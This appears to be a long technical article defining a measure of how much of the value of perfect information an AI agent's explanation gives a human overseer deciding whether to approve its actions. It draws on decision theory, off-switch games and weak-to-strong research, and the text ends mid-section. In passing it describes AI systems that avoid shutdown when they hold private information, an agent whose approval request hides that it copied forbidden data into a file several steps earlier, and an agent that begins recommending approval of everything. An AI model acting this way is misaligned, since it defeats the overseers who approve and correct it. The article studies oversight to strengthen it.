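# The share of the expected value of perfect information that an explanation recovers

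## The overseer's decision and what perfect information is worth

In decision analysis, the value of information measures how much better a person can expect to do if they learn something before making a decision. Analysts have used it since the 1960s to judge whether a test, a survey or a sample is worth its cost.

The same concept can be used to evaluate the explanations that AI systems give people. An AI agent, here a language model that runs commands, edits files and sends messages on someone's behalf, often asks a person, the overseer, to approve a consequential step before taking it. The overseer makes the final decision but usually knows less than the agent about what the step will do and cannot absorb everything the agent has on record, so the agent explains the step. One proposed score for the explanation is the improvement it brings in the overseer's decisions divided by the improvement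 that full information would bring. This ratio builds on the older ideas of the decision problem, the expected payoff, the threshold and the expected value of perfect information.

### Why an agent that defers has to explain

An agent that lets a human make the final decision gains from doing so only if the human can tell good proposals from bad ones. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait while a human allows or blocks it. The robot aims to do what is good for the human but is uncertain what that is. If the human always allows good actions and blocks bad ones, waiting is never worse than the other two options. If the human judges badly, the advantage of waiting shrinks and can become negative. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler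 to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to put a big red off switch within the toddler's reach.

The human in that game knows what the proposed action is worth. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, drops this assumption and lets the AI hold private information. Even with a perfectly rational human, the AI then sometimes avoids shutdown in optimal play. More communication between the two never lowers their common expected payoff, but a limited channel can make the AI defer less often than it would with no communication. A higher payoff therefore does not imply more deference, and the yardstick here measures payoff. Other designs make deference part of the agent's procedure. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), the agent may at any step let a mentor select the action. There too, the result of deferring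 can be no better than the mentor's choice.

Current approval prompts give overseers little information to judge a request by. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports about agents working on people's files, found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 reports, the prompt showed a command but not its effect. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a subtler case. A user allows an agent to send an auditor summary totals only, and the agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The tool, recipient and file name are all acceptable, but the request doesn't show that the agent copied raw invoice rows into the file several steps earlier.

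Overseers also become less attentive as prompts accumulate. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. The company also gave 1,053 paid testers coding sessions in which one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic published these numbers to support an automated check that replaces manual approval. The testers were also not guarding their own code, so developers on real projects may be more careful. But even if they refused three times as often, they would still approve most of the dangerous commands.

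An explanation may not help the overseer. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions, roughly half of which gave people an explanation. The explanations did not lead to significantly better decisions. We therefore have to measure whether a given explanation improved a given overseer's choices, and to do that we need an exact description of the choice.

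### The decision problem and its threshold

A decision problem has four parts: the actions available, the possible states of the world, the probability of each state, and a payoff for every action in every state. Guo and colleagues use this definition for explanations, adding a model of how the signals a person sees go together with the true state. The expected payoff of an action is the average of its payoffs over the states, weighted by their probabilities:

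E[u(a, s)] = sum over states s of p(s) × u(a, s)

where a is the action, s the state, p(s) its probability and u the payoff.

In this example, an agent proposes changes to a live system, such as a company's payment service, and an overseer can approve or refuse each one. From experience, 30% of proposals are harmful. This is the prior, the probability of harm before anyone looks at the particular proposal. The payoffs and the 30% are invented.

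| Action | Harmless proposal (70%) | Harmful proposal (30%) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 10 | −40 | −5 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Approving a change yields 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −5 on average, so an overseer who knows only the prior should refuse every change, for a payoff of 0. The company then loses all the harmless changes, which are 70% of what the agent proposes.

The units need not be money. Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) point out in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* that patients cured or hours of research time will also work, provided that each additional unit counts about as much as the last. In the example, the unit could be an hour of engineers' time, where a good change saves 10 hours and a bad one takes 40 to repair.

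Refusing is right at 30% and would be wrong at 5%, so somewhere between lies a probability of harm at which the two actions are equally good. That probability is the threshold. With q for the probability of harm, approving has an expected payoff of 10(1 − q) − 40q, which is zero at q = 0.2. In general, if approving a harmless proposal gains G and approving a harmful one loses L,

threshold = G / (G + L)

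which here gives 10 / 50, or 20%. Below 20% the overseer should approve and above it refuse. Only the ratio of the two stakes matters: with payoffs of 1 and −4 the threshold would be the same. Doctors face the same structure when they decide whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives such thresholds from the benefits and risks of the treatment and the reliability and risks of the available tests.

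### The expected value of perfect information

Suppose now that the overseer could learn, before each decision, whether the proposal is harmful. They would approve every harmless one and refuse every harmful one, for an expected payoff of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. Without the knowledge the best they could do was 0. The difference, 7, is the expected value of perfect information, or EVPI:

EVPI = E[max over a of u(a, s)] − max over a of E[u(a, s)]

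The two terms differ only in the order of the operations. In the left term, the overseer sees the state before picking the best action for it, whereas in the right term they pick one action before learning the state.

Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966) illustrates the idea with a company bidding for a construction contract that goes to the lowest bidder. A clairvoyant offers to reveal the lowest rival bid, and Howard asks what the company should pay to learn it. If the company knows that bid, it can bid just under it when this covers the expected cost of the work, and stay out otherwise. The information is worth the expected profit with this knowledge minus the expected profit of the best bid made without it.

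Raiffa and Schlaifer had set out the general formulas five years earlier at the Harvard Business School, in a book about how much a decision-maker should spend on sampling before acting. They wrote in the preface that it was "better than even money" that any particular formula in the book had already appeared in print, and they acknowledged debts to others, including Wald, Blackwell and Savage. They derive EVPI from opportunity loss, which is the payoff of the best action in a given state minus the payoff of the action taken. An overseer who refuses everything loses 10 on each harmless proposal and nothing on each harmful one, so the expected opportunity loss is 0.7 × 10, which is again 7. The expected value of perfect information equals the expected opportunity loss of the best uninformed choice.

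This way of counting also shows why EVPI is never negative. In each state, the best action for that state does at least as well as the uninformed choice, because the uninformed choice is one of the options. The gain from knowing the state is therefore never negative, and neither is its average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call their result about the rational human exactly analogous to this theorem. By waiting, the robot learns from the human's answer whether the action is good.

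The argument assumes an ideal overseer, who updates beliefs correctly and then takes the best action. A real person can be worse off for learning something true. For example, an overseer who would have refused a harmful change, but approves it after misreading an accurate log, ends up 40 units worse off than without the log.

EVPI is zero when no fact about the state could change the choice. Suppose the live system is due to close tomorrow, so that even a harmless change brings no benefit and installing it loses 1. Approving then yields −1 if the change is harmless and −40 if it is harmful, while refusing yields 0. The overseer is as unsure as before whether the proposal is harmful, but even a clear, complete and accurate explanation of it would have no value for the decision, because they would refuse either way.

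With the original payoffs restored, EVPI depends on how common harmful proposals are:

| Probability of harm | Best choice on the prior | Payoff of that choice | Payoff with perfect information | EVPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | approve | 7.5 | 9.5 | 2 |
| 20% | either | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 30% | refuse | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| 50% | refuse | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 90% | refuse | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The value of perfect information peaks at the threshold, 20%, rather than at 50%, where the overseer is most uncertain about the facts. At 50% the case for refusing is already strong, and information would overturn the decision only half the time. *The Value of Information and Intensity of Preference* proves, under broad conditions, that the value of an information source, in utility units, is greatest when the decision-maker is indifferent between the options and falls as the preference for one grows. The same explanation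 can therefore be worth a lot in one deployment and almost nothing in another, just because the agent's proposals are harmful at different rates.

### Imperfect information

No explanation amounts to perfect information. Raiffa and Schlaifer had a parallel quantity for evidence that only shifts the probabilities, the expected value of sample information, or EVSI. If z is the evidence the overseer receives, then

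EVSI = E over z of [max over a of E[u(a, s) | z]] − max over a of E[u(a, s)]

After seeing z, the overseer revises the probabilities by Bayes' rule and takes the action that is best under them. The formula averages over the possible values of z. Guo and colleagues use the same difference when they treat an explanation as a signal. They call the term with the signal the rational benchmark and the term without it the rational baseline.

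Suppose an automated check flags 80% of harmful proposals and 10% of harmless ones. When the check does not flag a proposal, the probability of harm drops from 30% to 8.7%, which is below the threshold, so the ideal overseer approves. When it does, the probability rises to 77% and the overseer refuses. The expected payoff is 0.63 × 10 − 0.06 × 40 = 3.9. Without the check it would be 0, so the check is worth 3.9.

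A weaker check flags only 40% of the harmful proposals and, as before, 10% of the harmless ones. The probability of harm falls to 22% without a flag, which is still above the threshold, and rises to 63% with one. The overseer refuses either way, so the check has zero value, even though it provides evidence about harm. An ideal overseer gains from imperfect information only when some possible message would move the probability across the threshold.

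EVSI can never exceed EVPI, because an ideal overseer's opportunity loss can't fall below zero, whatever the evidence. Raiffa and Schlaifer subtract the cost of sampling from EVSI to get the net gain of sampling. For an explanation, that cost is mainly the overseer's time and attention. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, reviewers took a median of 16.3 seconds with a conventional approval prompt and 33.2 seconds with the study's own display of the evidence, and they rated the work with the display as more demanding. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* turns such burdens into a rule for medical tests. It sets two thresholds for the probability of disease, one between withholding treatment and testing and the other between testing and treating at once, and a test makes sense only when the probability lies between them.

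### From the ideal overseer to a real one

The ideal overseer sets the scale, but the person at the keyboard makes the decisions. Suppose that this person, with no explanation, approves 60% of harmless proposals and 30% of harmful ones. The expected payoff is

0.7 × 0.6 × 10 − 0.3 × 0.3 × 40 = 4.2 − 3.6 = 0.6

With an explanation from the agent, the same person approves 80% of harmless proposals and 5% of harmful ones, for an expected value of 5.6 − 0.6 = 5.0. The table compares both cases with full information and breaks down the remaining loss by type of error.

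| Overseer | Expected payoff | Lost by refusing harmless proposals | Lost by approving harmful ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided (V0) | 0.6 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| With the explanation (VE) | 5.0 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| With full information (VF) | 7.0 | 0 | 0 |

The unaided overseer has some ability to tell harmful proposals from the others, but approving proposals on that basis is barely worthwhile. Of those they approve, 17.6% are harmful, just under the 20% at which approving stops being worthwhile. Someone with no such ability who approved everything would have an expected value of −5. Most of the gain from the explanation comes from the harmful proposals it helps the overseer catch, because approving a harmful proposal loses four times as much as rejecting one that isn't harmful.

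Real reviewers may improve less evenly than the invented overseer, who gets better at both approving and refusing. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers make 960 approval decisions, half of them on requests that broke the user's instructions, with a different interface for each group of 20. The group using the conventional prompt approved 55.0% of forbidden requests and 91.7% of legitimate ones, compared with 24.2% and 85.8% for the group using the researchers' own display. The analysis was exploratory and the groups were small, but the drop in bad approvals is large. Whether it justifies the slight drop in legitimate approvals depends on the payoffs, which a plain accuracy score ignores because it counts both errors alike.

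EVPI is 7 because it is measured from the best choice on the prior alone, which was to refuse everything for a payoff of 0. The unaided overseer already achieves 0.6, so full information could add only 6.4, which is the ratio's denominator.

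## How the share is defined and what it can and cannot show

The explanation in the running example raises the overseer's expected payoff from 0.6 to 5.0, and full information would raise it to 7.0. The explanation therefore brings 4.4 of the 6.4 units on offer, or 69% of them. The share recovered is this fraction:

share = (VE − V0) / (VF − V0)

V0 is the expected payoff of the overseer's decisions without the explanation, VE is their expected payoff with it, and VF is their expected payoff with full information. A share of 0 means the overseer decides no better on average than without the explanation, and a share of 1 means they decide as well as they would with full information.

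The same number follows from what the overseer loses. The unaided overseer falls short of full information by VF − V0, and the overseer with the explanation by VF − VE, which is the residual loss. So

share = 1 − (VF − VE) / (VF − V0)

which in the example is 1 − 2.0/6.4, again 0.69. Lecturers at Linköping University present the value of sample information in the same two ways, as a rise in expected payoff and as a fall in expected loss.

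Decision analysis has an older ratio of this form, the efficiency of sample information, which is EVSI divided by EVPI. Florida Gulf Coast University's *Module One Notes* work through a case in which a manufacturer can make a product, buy it in or do nothing, and demand has a 35% chance of being low. On the prior, the best choice is to make the product, with an expected payoff of $51,500. Knowing the demand in advance would add $10,500. A market researcher who predicts low demand correctly 90% of the time and high demand 80% of the time would add about $6,900, an efficiency of 65.7%. By the same calculation, the automated check that was worth 3.9 in the running example has an efficiency of 3.9/7, or 56%.

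Since EVSI lies between zero and EVPI, the efficiency stays between 0 and 1 whenever EVPI is above zero. The share can fall outside that range because V0 and VE come from the decisions of a real person, who may ignore the prior, misread the explanation or know something that the AI does not.

### Rescaling and shifting the payoffs

The share does not depend on the unit of the payoffs or on where their zero lies. Suppose we replace every payoff u by k × u + c, where k is positive. Each of the three values is an average of payoffs, so V0 becomes kV0 + c, and VE and VF change in the same way. The new share is

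(kVE + c − kV0 − c) / (kVF + c − kV0 − c) = k(VE − V0) / k(VF − V0) = (VE − V0) / (VF − V0)

The share stays the same if every payoff is multiplied by the same positive factor k or has the same constant added to it, because the constant cancels in each difference and k cancels when one difference is divided by the other. A company that measures payoffs in engineers' hours therefore gets the same share as one that multiplies those hours by a fixed wage.

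The constant may differ from one state to another, as long as it is the same for every action. Suppose each harmful proposal lowers the company's payoff by 5 units whether or not the overseer approves it, because someone has to investigate why the agent made it. The overseer's choice does not affect how many proposals are harmful, so all three values fall by 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, and the share does not change.

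Other changes do move the share. The table keeps the overseer's approval rates fixed and alters the decision problem around them.

| Decision problem | V0 | VE | VF | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 0.6 | 5.0 | 7.0 | 0.69 |
| Every payoff multiplied by 100 | 60 | 500 | 700 | 0.69 |
| Every harmful proposal costs 5 more, approved or not | −0.9 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 0.69 |
| Approving a harmful proposal costs 10 instead of 40 | 3.3 | 5.45 | 7.0 | 0.58 |
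| 5% of proposals are harmful instead of 30% | 5.1 | 7.5 | 9.5 | 0.55 |

In the last two rows, the overseer reads the same explanations and reacts to them the same way, yet the share drops by more than a tenth. The share therefore depends on the explanation, the overseer and the decision problem together. A share measured on a test set where half the proposals are harmful will not carry over to a deployment where one in twenty is harmful.

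### Which baseline

The share of 0.69 uses the overseer's own unaided decisions as the baseline. If the baseline is instead an ideal overseer who knows only the prior, refuses everything and gets 0, the share is (5.0 − 0)/(7.0 − 0) = 0.71. This is slightly higher because it credits the explanation with the 0.6 that the overseer could achieve without it.

The two baselines are easy to mix up. Dividing the overseer's measured gain in an experiment, 4.4, by the textbook EVPI, 7.0, gives 0.63, which has no clear meaning. Even a perfect explanation would score only 6.4/7.0, or 0.91, because the overseer already earns part of the EVPI unaided. With a worse overseer, the same calculation can give a share above 100%. Someone who approves everything has an unaided value of −5, so an explanation that brings them to 5.0 adds 10 units, or 143% of EVPI. Measured from their own baseline, the share is 10/12,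 or 0.83. Guo and colleagues note that an experiment can produce a share above 100% when participants without the explanation do worse than an ideal agent who knows only the prior. They regard this as a sign of poor task design, since the experimenters could have improved the decisions simply by telling participants the prior.

The two consistent baselines can also give very different shares, as they do when 5% of proposals are harmful. With the explanation, the overseer goes from 5.1 to 7.5, a share of 0.55 against their own baseline. But the overseer would also get 7.5 by approving everything, so the share is zero against the ideal overseer who knows only the prior. The explanation did help this person, but a one-line instruction to approve every request would have helped just as much and taken less time to read. For someone deciding whether to deploy the explanation, the second fact matters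 at least as much as the first, so it makes sense to compute both shares.

The share is hard to compare between people because it depends on each person's baseline. Suppose a novice starts at −5 and an experienced engineer at 3, the same explanation brings both to 5, and perfect information would bring both to 7. The novice's share is 10/12, or 0.83, and the engineer's is 2/4, or 0.50, although they now decide equally well. Research on training strong AI models with labels from weaker ones often uses a ratio of the same form and has had a similar problem. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) found that differences in this ratio between weak models gave no meaningful insight, and used plain test accuracy in the main text. One likely reason is that the baseline changes with the weak model.

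We also have to specify what the unaided overseer sees. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, describe this problem for debate, a method in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a weaker judge. In some experiments, only the debaters have read the passage that the question is about. A judge who answers without a debate then has less information as well as less help, and the comparison can't separate the effects of the two. Similarly, if an overseer without an explanation of an agent's action sees only a command, and the explanation includes the list of changed files, part of the gain comes from the list, which the company could have displayed on its own. We should measure V0 with an overseer who sees whatever the approval screen would show anyway.

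Earlier debate experiments tried to avoid this problem by comparing debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues object that this baseline is also weak, since hearing both sides will beat a method in which the judge hears only the wrong side half the time. In their own small experiment, with 100 questions and one judge model, consultancy gave the AI less incentive to argue for the true answer than a judge who ignored it did, so a method could beat consultancy and still be no better than ignoring the AI.

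### Why not use accuracy

Accuracy, the fraction of decisions that are right, is simpler than the share and needs no payoffs. The unaided overseer is right on 63% of proposals, and the explanation raises this to 84.5%. A second explanation could reassure the overseer about harmless proposals without revealing harmful ones. The overseer would then approve 95% of harmless proposals and still approve 30% of harmful ones.

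| | Approves harmless | Approves harmful | Accuracy | Expected payoff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 60% | 30% | 63.0% | 0.6 | 0 |
| First explanation | 80% | 5% | 84.5% | 5.0 | 0.69 |
| Second explanation | 95% | 30% | 87.5% | 3.05 | 0.38 |

The second explanation leads to higher accuracy but a much lower share. Most proposals are harmless, so a modest improvement on them adds more correct decisions than a large improvement on the harmful ones. The share is lower because approving a harmful proposal loses four times as much as approving a harmless one gains.

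Accuracy has a payoff table with 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one. Adding a constant within one state changes nothing, as the previous table showed, so this table is equivalent to one in which a harmful approval loses exactly as much as a harmless one gains. The overseer's threshold would then be 50% instead of 20%. With these payoffs, the first explanation's share is 0.58 and the second's is 0.66. The first becomes better once a harmful approval loses more than 1.4 times what a harmless one gains, because its advantage on harmful proposals is worth 0.3 × 0.25 × L and the second's advantage on harmless ones is worth 0.7 × 0.15 × G.

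When harmful proposals are rare, accuracy can fall while decisions improve. Suppose that 5% of proposals are harmful and an overseer approves every proposal, which makes them right 95% of the time. An explanation then helps them catch half of the harmful proposals but also leads them to refuse 4% of the harmless ones. Accuracy drops to 93.7%, but the expected payoff rises from 7.5 to 8.12, a share of 0.31.

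The best-known ratio of this form in AI research nevertheless uses accuracy. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied whether a weak supervisor can bring out the abilities of a much stronger model, as a stand-in for humans supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The experiments at OpenAI had three steps. The researchers trained a small model on correct labels and measured its accuracy, the weak performance. They then trained a large model on labels that the small one produced, which gave the weak-to-strong performance. Finally they trained the same large model on correct labels to get the strong ceiling. Their measure, performance gap recovered, is

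(weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

When a GPT-2-level model supervised GPT-4, the share of the performance gap recovered was typically about half on language tasks. It reached nearly 80% with an added training term that strengthened GPT-4's confidence in its own predictions. For reward modelling, which means predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer, the share was usually only about 10%.

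Other groups have adopted the ratio, sometimes with different measures of performance. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) keeps the original formula. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) applies the ratio to excess risk, which is how far a model's error lies above the lowest achievable error. EleutherAI's blog post *weak to strong* applies it to ROC AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. None of these measures weights particular errors by how much value they lose. A performance gap recovered of 80% is therefore compatible with a low share of decision value if the remaining errors are the ones that lose the most.

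The analogy with explanations is also limited because the roles are reversed. In weak-to-strong training the weak model teaches the strong one, which then makes the predictions, whereas when an agent explains itself to an overseer, the strong party teaches and the weak one decides. The formula is the same, but a high value in one setting is no evidence of a high value in the other.

### What counts as full information

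So far VF has been the payoff of an overseer who knows the true state, meaning whether each proposal is harmful. VF − V0 is therefore the equivalent of EVPI for a real overseer. No explanation can be expected to close that gap, because the AI does not know the true state either.

A less demanding target is to recover everything the AI knows. Suppose the agent's records reveal 11 of every 12 harmful proposals, while the twelfth looks just like a harmless one. An ideal overseer who used the records perfectly would approve all harmless proposals and 1/12 of the harmful ones, for an expected payoff of 7 − 0.3 × 40/12 = 6. Burns and colleagues intend their strong ceiling to represent this target, describing it as corresponding to "everything the strong model knows". They could measure it only because they had correct labels, which they acknowledge nobody will have for tasks that AI systems can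 do and humans cannot evaluate.

Another target is what this particular overseer would decide after unlimited study of the records. It matters for deference because we ask the overseer in order to get their judgement, and an explanation substitutes for the study they have no time to do. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues draw a related contrast when they describe the limits of training AI on human ratings. Such training follows the supervisor's immediate volition, which is what she wants at first glance, rather than her extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for what she would want if, among other things, she knew more.

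Suppose that even after unlimited study our overseer would make the same choices as an ideal user of the records, except that out of caution they would still refuse one harmless proposal in 14. Their expected payoff would be 5.5. The same explanation then has three different shares:

| Full information means | VF | Share, own baseline | Share, prior-only baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing the true state | 7.0 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
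| Using all the AI knows | 6.0 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Deciding after unlimited study | 5.5 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

An AI developer who reports a share of 90% and a critic who reports 69% may be describing the same decisions with different targets. The lowest target gives the highest share. If the extra refusals are a mistake, this target treats that mistake as the best the overseer could do, so an explanation that corrected it would have a share above 1. If the refusals reflect something the overseer cares about, the payoff table is wrong because it leaves that out. We can't tell which is true from the overseer's choices alone.

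Using the true state as the target has the advantage of not depending on any particular AI. If the target is the AI's knowledge instead, the share can fall when the AI improves. For example, if a new version of the agent knows the true state of every proposal but the overseer's decisions stay the same, VF rises from 6 to 7 and the share drops from 0.81 to 0.69. Burns and colleagues found a similar effect on chess puzzles, where the performance gap recovered by a given weak supervisor shrank as the student model grew.

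### Splitting the share into explaining and knowing

We can use two of these targets together to find out where the value goes missing. Write VA for the expected payoff of perfect use of the AI's knowledge and VT for that of knowing the true state. Then

(VE − V0) / (VT − V0) = (VE − V0) / (VA − V0) × (VA − V0) / (VT − V0)

because VA − V0 cancels. Measured from the ideal overseer who knows only the prior, so that V0 is 0, the example gives

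5/7 = 5/6 × 6/7

The factor 5/6 is the fraction of the AI's useful knowledge that reached the decisions. The factor 6/7 is the fraction of the value of perfect information that the AI could provide. With the overseer's own baseline, the split is 4.4/5.4 × 5.4/6.4, or 0.81 × 0.84. The middle terms cancel only if both factors use the same baseline.

The split matters because the same overall share can call for opposite remedies. Compare three agents whose overseers all reach an expected payoff of 5:

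| Agent | Value of perfect use of its knowledge | Explaining | Knowing | Overall share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains everything it knows, but knows less | 5 | 5/5 | 5/7 | 0.71 |
| Running example | 6 | 5/6 | 6/7 | 0.71 |
| Knows the state of every proposal, but explains poorly | 7 | 5/7 | 7/7 | 0.71 |

Better explanations cannot help the first agent, which needs more tests or better access to the live system, while the last agent needs no new facts.

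The explaining factor combines the quality of the explanation with how well the overseer uses it. A clear explanation that a tired reviewer skims can give the same number as a muddled one that a reviewer reads carefully.

A high explaining factor also does not show that the overseer has checked anything. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary protocol, OpenTrust, in which the AI picks an answer and the judge always believes it. Current models mostly choose the right answer. On a sample of school maths problems, the model they tried argued for the correct answer over 90% of the time. OpenTrust would therefore score well on judge accuracy, even though it provides no oversight. An overseer can get a high share in the same way. If an agent's recommendation is right for 96% of harmless and 96% of harmful proposals, an overseer who always follows it scores 6.24, for a share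 of 0.88. If the agent later starts to recommend approval every time and the overseer still follows it, the score falls to −5, for a share of −0.88.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues conclude that judge accuracy is the wrong measure for oversight and propose another, the agent score difference, which compares how strongly the judge believes an AI arguing for the true answer with how strongly they believe one arguing for the false answer. If the judge gives the honest AI's answer a probability of 0.8 and the dishonest AI's answer 0.6, the score is log(0.8) − log(0.6), about 0.29. An overseer who believes everything gives both a probability of 1, so the score is zero. The share measures the value of decisions with the agent as it behaves now, so it is not enough on its own when the agent's honesty is in doubt. The agent score difference gives an idea of how much the agent gains by being honest.

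### When the share is negative, above 1 or undefined

The share is negative when the explanation makes decisions worse. If a persuasive explanation leads the overseer to approve 90% of harmless proposals and 60% of harmful ones, the expected payoff falls from 0.6 to −0.9 and the share is −0.23. The worst possible overseer, who refuses every harmless proposal and approves every harmful one, would have an expected payoff of −12 and a share of −1.97.

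That floor drops as the unaided overseer gets better, because the same loss is divided by a smaller gap. Suppose 90% of proposals are harmful, and an overseer refuses all of those and approves 90% of the harmless ones. The overseer's unaided value is 0.9, and the full-information value is 1.0. If an explanation leads them to approve one in 200 harmful proposals and changes nothing else, the share is −1.8. A gap this small is common where the right choice is usually obvious. Lecture slides from NOAA, the US ocean and atmosphere agency, point out that people who already decide close to optimally have little to gain.

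When V0 equals VF, the share is 0/0 and has no value. In its replication of weak-to-strong training, EleutherAI excluded four of its 25 datasets for this reason, because the weak model, the student and the ceiling all scored above 0.999 and left no gap to recover. One of its graphs also cuts off points with extremely low values. Since a share can fall without limit but rarely rises above 1, a few such points can greatly lower an average over many tasks. Burns and colleagues reported the median across their language tasks, which is less sensitive to extreme values.

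The share can be defined for a real overseer even when the EVPI is zero. In the example of the live system that will close tomorrow, an overseer who keeps approving 60% of harmless and 30% of harmful proposals loses 4.02 units per proposal. An explanation that reminds them of the closure could recover all of that loss.

The share can't exceed 1 when full information means knowing the true state and the payoff table is right, because no decision beats the best action in each state. It can exceed 1 with the other targets. Suppose the overseer has heard from a colleague about a fault that the agent's records do not show, and so catches half of the harmful proposals that the records miss. The expected payoff is then 6.5, above the 6 that the AI's knowledge could support, and the share is 5.9/5.4, or 1.09. The share is calculated correctly, but the ceiling is too low because it leaves out what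 the overseer learned from the colleague. Guo and colleagues suggest checking whether an ideal agent does better when the human's unaided decisions are added to the AI's data. If it does, they use the higher value as the upper bound.

If the ceiling is below the unaided value, the share has the wrong sign. With V0 = 3, VF = 2 and VE = 1, the explanation lowers the overseer's value by two units, yet the formula gives (−2)/(−1) = 2, which looks like a large success. The ceiling does sometimes fall below the unaided value when researchers measure performance gap recovered, because a weak model can beat the large model that serves as the ceiling. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) treats the ratio as invalid in those cases and leaves it blank. We should check that the denominator is positive before interpreting the share.

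### What the share leaves out

The share is a ratio, so it does not show how much value is at stake. Suppose full information would be worth 1,000 units in one decision problem and 1 unit in another. An explanation with a share of 90% in the first leaves 100 units unrecovered, which is 125 times the 0.8 units left by an explanation with a share of 20% in the second. Someone with time to improve only one of them should probably choose the first, unless the AI lacks the knowledge needed to recover the remaining 100 units.

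The residual loss, VF − VE, keeps this information. In the running example it is 2.0 units per proposal. This is also the most that a better explanation could add, just as EVPI is the most that a manufacturer should pay a market researcher. If a longer explanation would take more than 2.0 units of the overseer's time per proposal, it is not worth writing. The total loss grows with the number of proposals. If the unit is an hour of engineers' time, an agent that makes 10 proposals a month loses 20 hours a month, and one that makes 1,000 loses 2,000 hours, though the share is 0.69 in both cases.

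An average of shares also doesn't reflect the size of the gaps. The explanations for the two decision problems above have an average share of 55%. If we swap the shares, so that the large problem gets 20% and the small one 90%, the average is still 55%, but the total loss rises from 100.8 to 800.1 units. Dividing the summed gains by the summed gaps instead gives 90% before the swap and 20% after it.

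Adding up losses from different decisions requires a common unit in which every additional unit counts the same. Money is not such a unit for a risk-averse company, because each further dollar lost matters more than the last. Expected utility accounts for this, but it can rank information for different departments of a company differently from what the company would pay for it. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* considers two departments of one organisation that share the same attitude to risk. The first can take nothing or an even gamble on winning or losing $1,000. The second can take a sure $1,000 or a gamble with a 90% chance of winning $2,000 and a 10% chance of losing $2,000. For a certain range of moderate risk aversion, information about the first gamble brings the larger gain in expected utility, but the organisation would pay more for information about the second.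 The two measures are certain to rank information the same way across decision problems only if utility is linear in money.

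## What an explanation adds for an ideal reader and for a real one

The numerator of the share, VE − V0, is the gain a real overseer gets from an explanation. An ideal overseer who reads the same explanation may gain much more, or nothing, and comparing the two gains helps locate the missing value. Guo and colleagues make this comparison in a framework published in 2026 at the machine learning conference ICML. Their framework is the published work most similar to the share.

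### Three values of one explanation

Write R(x) for the rational benchmark for x, the expected payoff of an ideal overseer who sees x before deciding, which was the first term in the formula for EVSI. R(nothing) is the rational baseline, the payoff of the best choice on the prior. In the running example, the inputs to an explanation are the agent's records, such as the files it read and the output of the commands it ran. They reveal 11 of every 12 harmful proposals, so R(records) = 6. Guo and colleagues define three values, here with the example's numbers:

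| Value | Formula | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretic | R(records) − R(nothing) | 6 − 0 = 6 |
| Human-complementary | R(records) − R(unaided decisions) | 6 − 0.6 = 5.4 |
| Behavioural | VE − V0 | 5.0 − 0.6 = 4.4 |

To find R(unaided decisions), we give an ideal decision-maker only the choices that the overseer made without the explanation, and let them choose again. They know how often the proposals this overseer approves are harmful, and how often the refused ones are. Here 17.6% of the approved proposals are harmful, which is below the 20% threshold, and 43% of the refused ones are, which is above it. The ideal decision-maker therefore keeps every choice and also gets 0.6.

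The behavioural value is the share's numerator. Guo and colleagues suggest judging its size against the other two values, and 4.4/5.4 is 0.81, the share we found earlier with the agent's knowledge as the target. This ratio equals the share only because the unaided choices left the ideal decision-maker nothing to correct. The two differ for the overseer who approves everything and goes from −5 to 5.0 with the explanation. The ideal decision-maker learns nothing from constant approval, refuses everything and gets 0, so the human-complementary value is 6. The behavioural value of 10 is 167% of that, while the share is 10/11, or 0.91. They differ because the share's denominator includes what the overseer loses by acting badly on what they know, while the human-complementary value includes only information they had not used.

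Guo and colleagues split the theoretic value into R(explanation) − R(nothing), which an ideal reader could get from the explanation alone, and R(records) − R(explanation), which requires the records as well. An explanation can help a real reader even if the first part is zero. For example, a note that the agent's recommendations are right nine times in ten is the same for every proposal, so it can't help anyone tell a harmful proposal from a harmless one. But it may still help an overseer decide when to trust their own judgement over the agent's. Guo and colleagues use this kind of case to argue that an explanation can improve people's decisions without letting them verify the AI's recommendation.

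### Why an explanation adds nothing for a reader who has the inputs

Their Proposition 1 concerns a reader who already has the inputs and the AI's recommendation. If a fixed rule computes the explanation from these, then

R(inputs, recommendation, explanation) = R(inputs, recommendation)

An ideal reader could have worked out the explanation without seeing it, so it can't change their beliefs. The proof relies on a theorem that David Blackwell published in 1951 and generalised in 1953.

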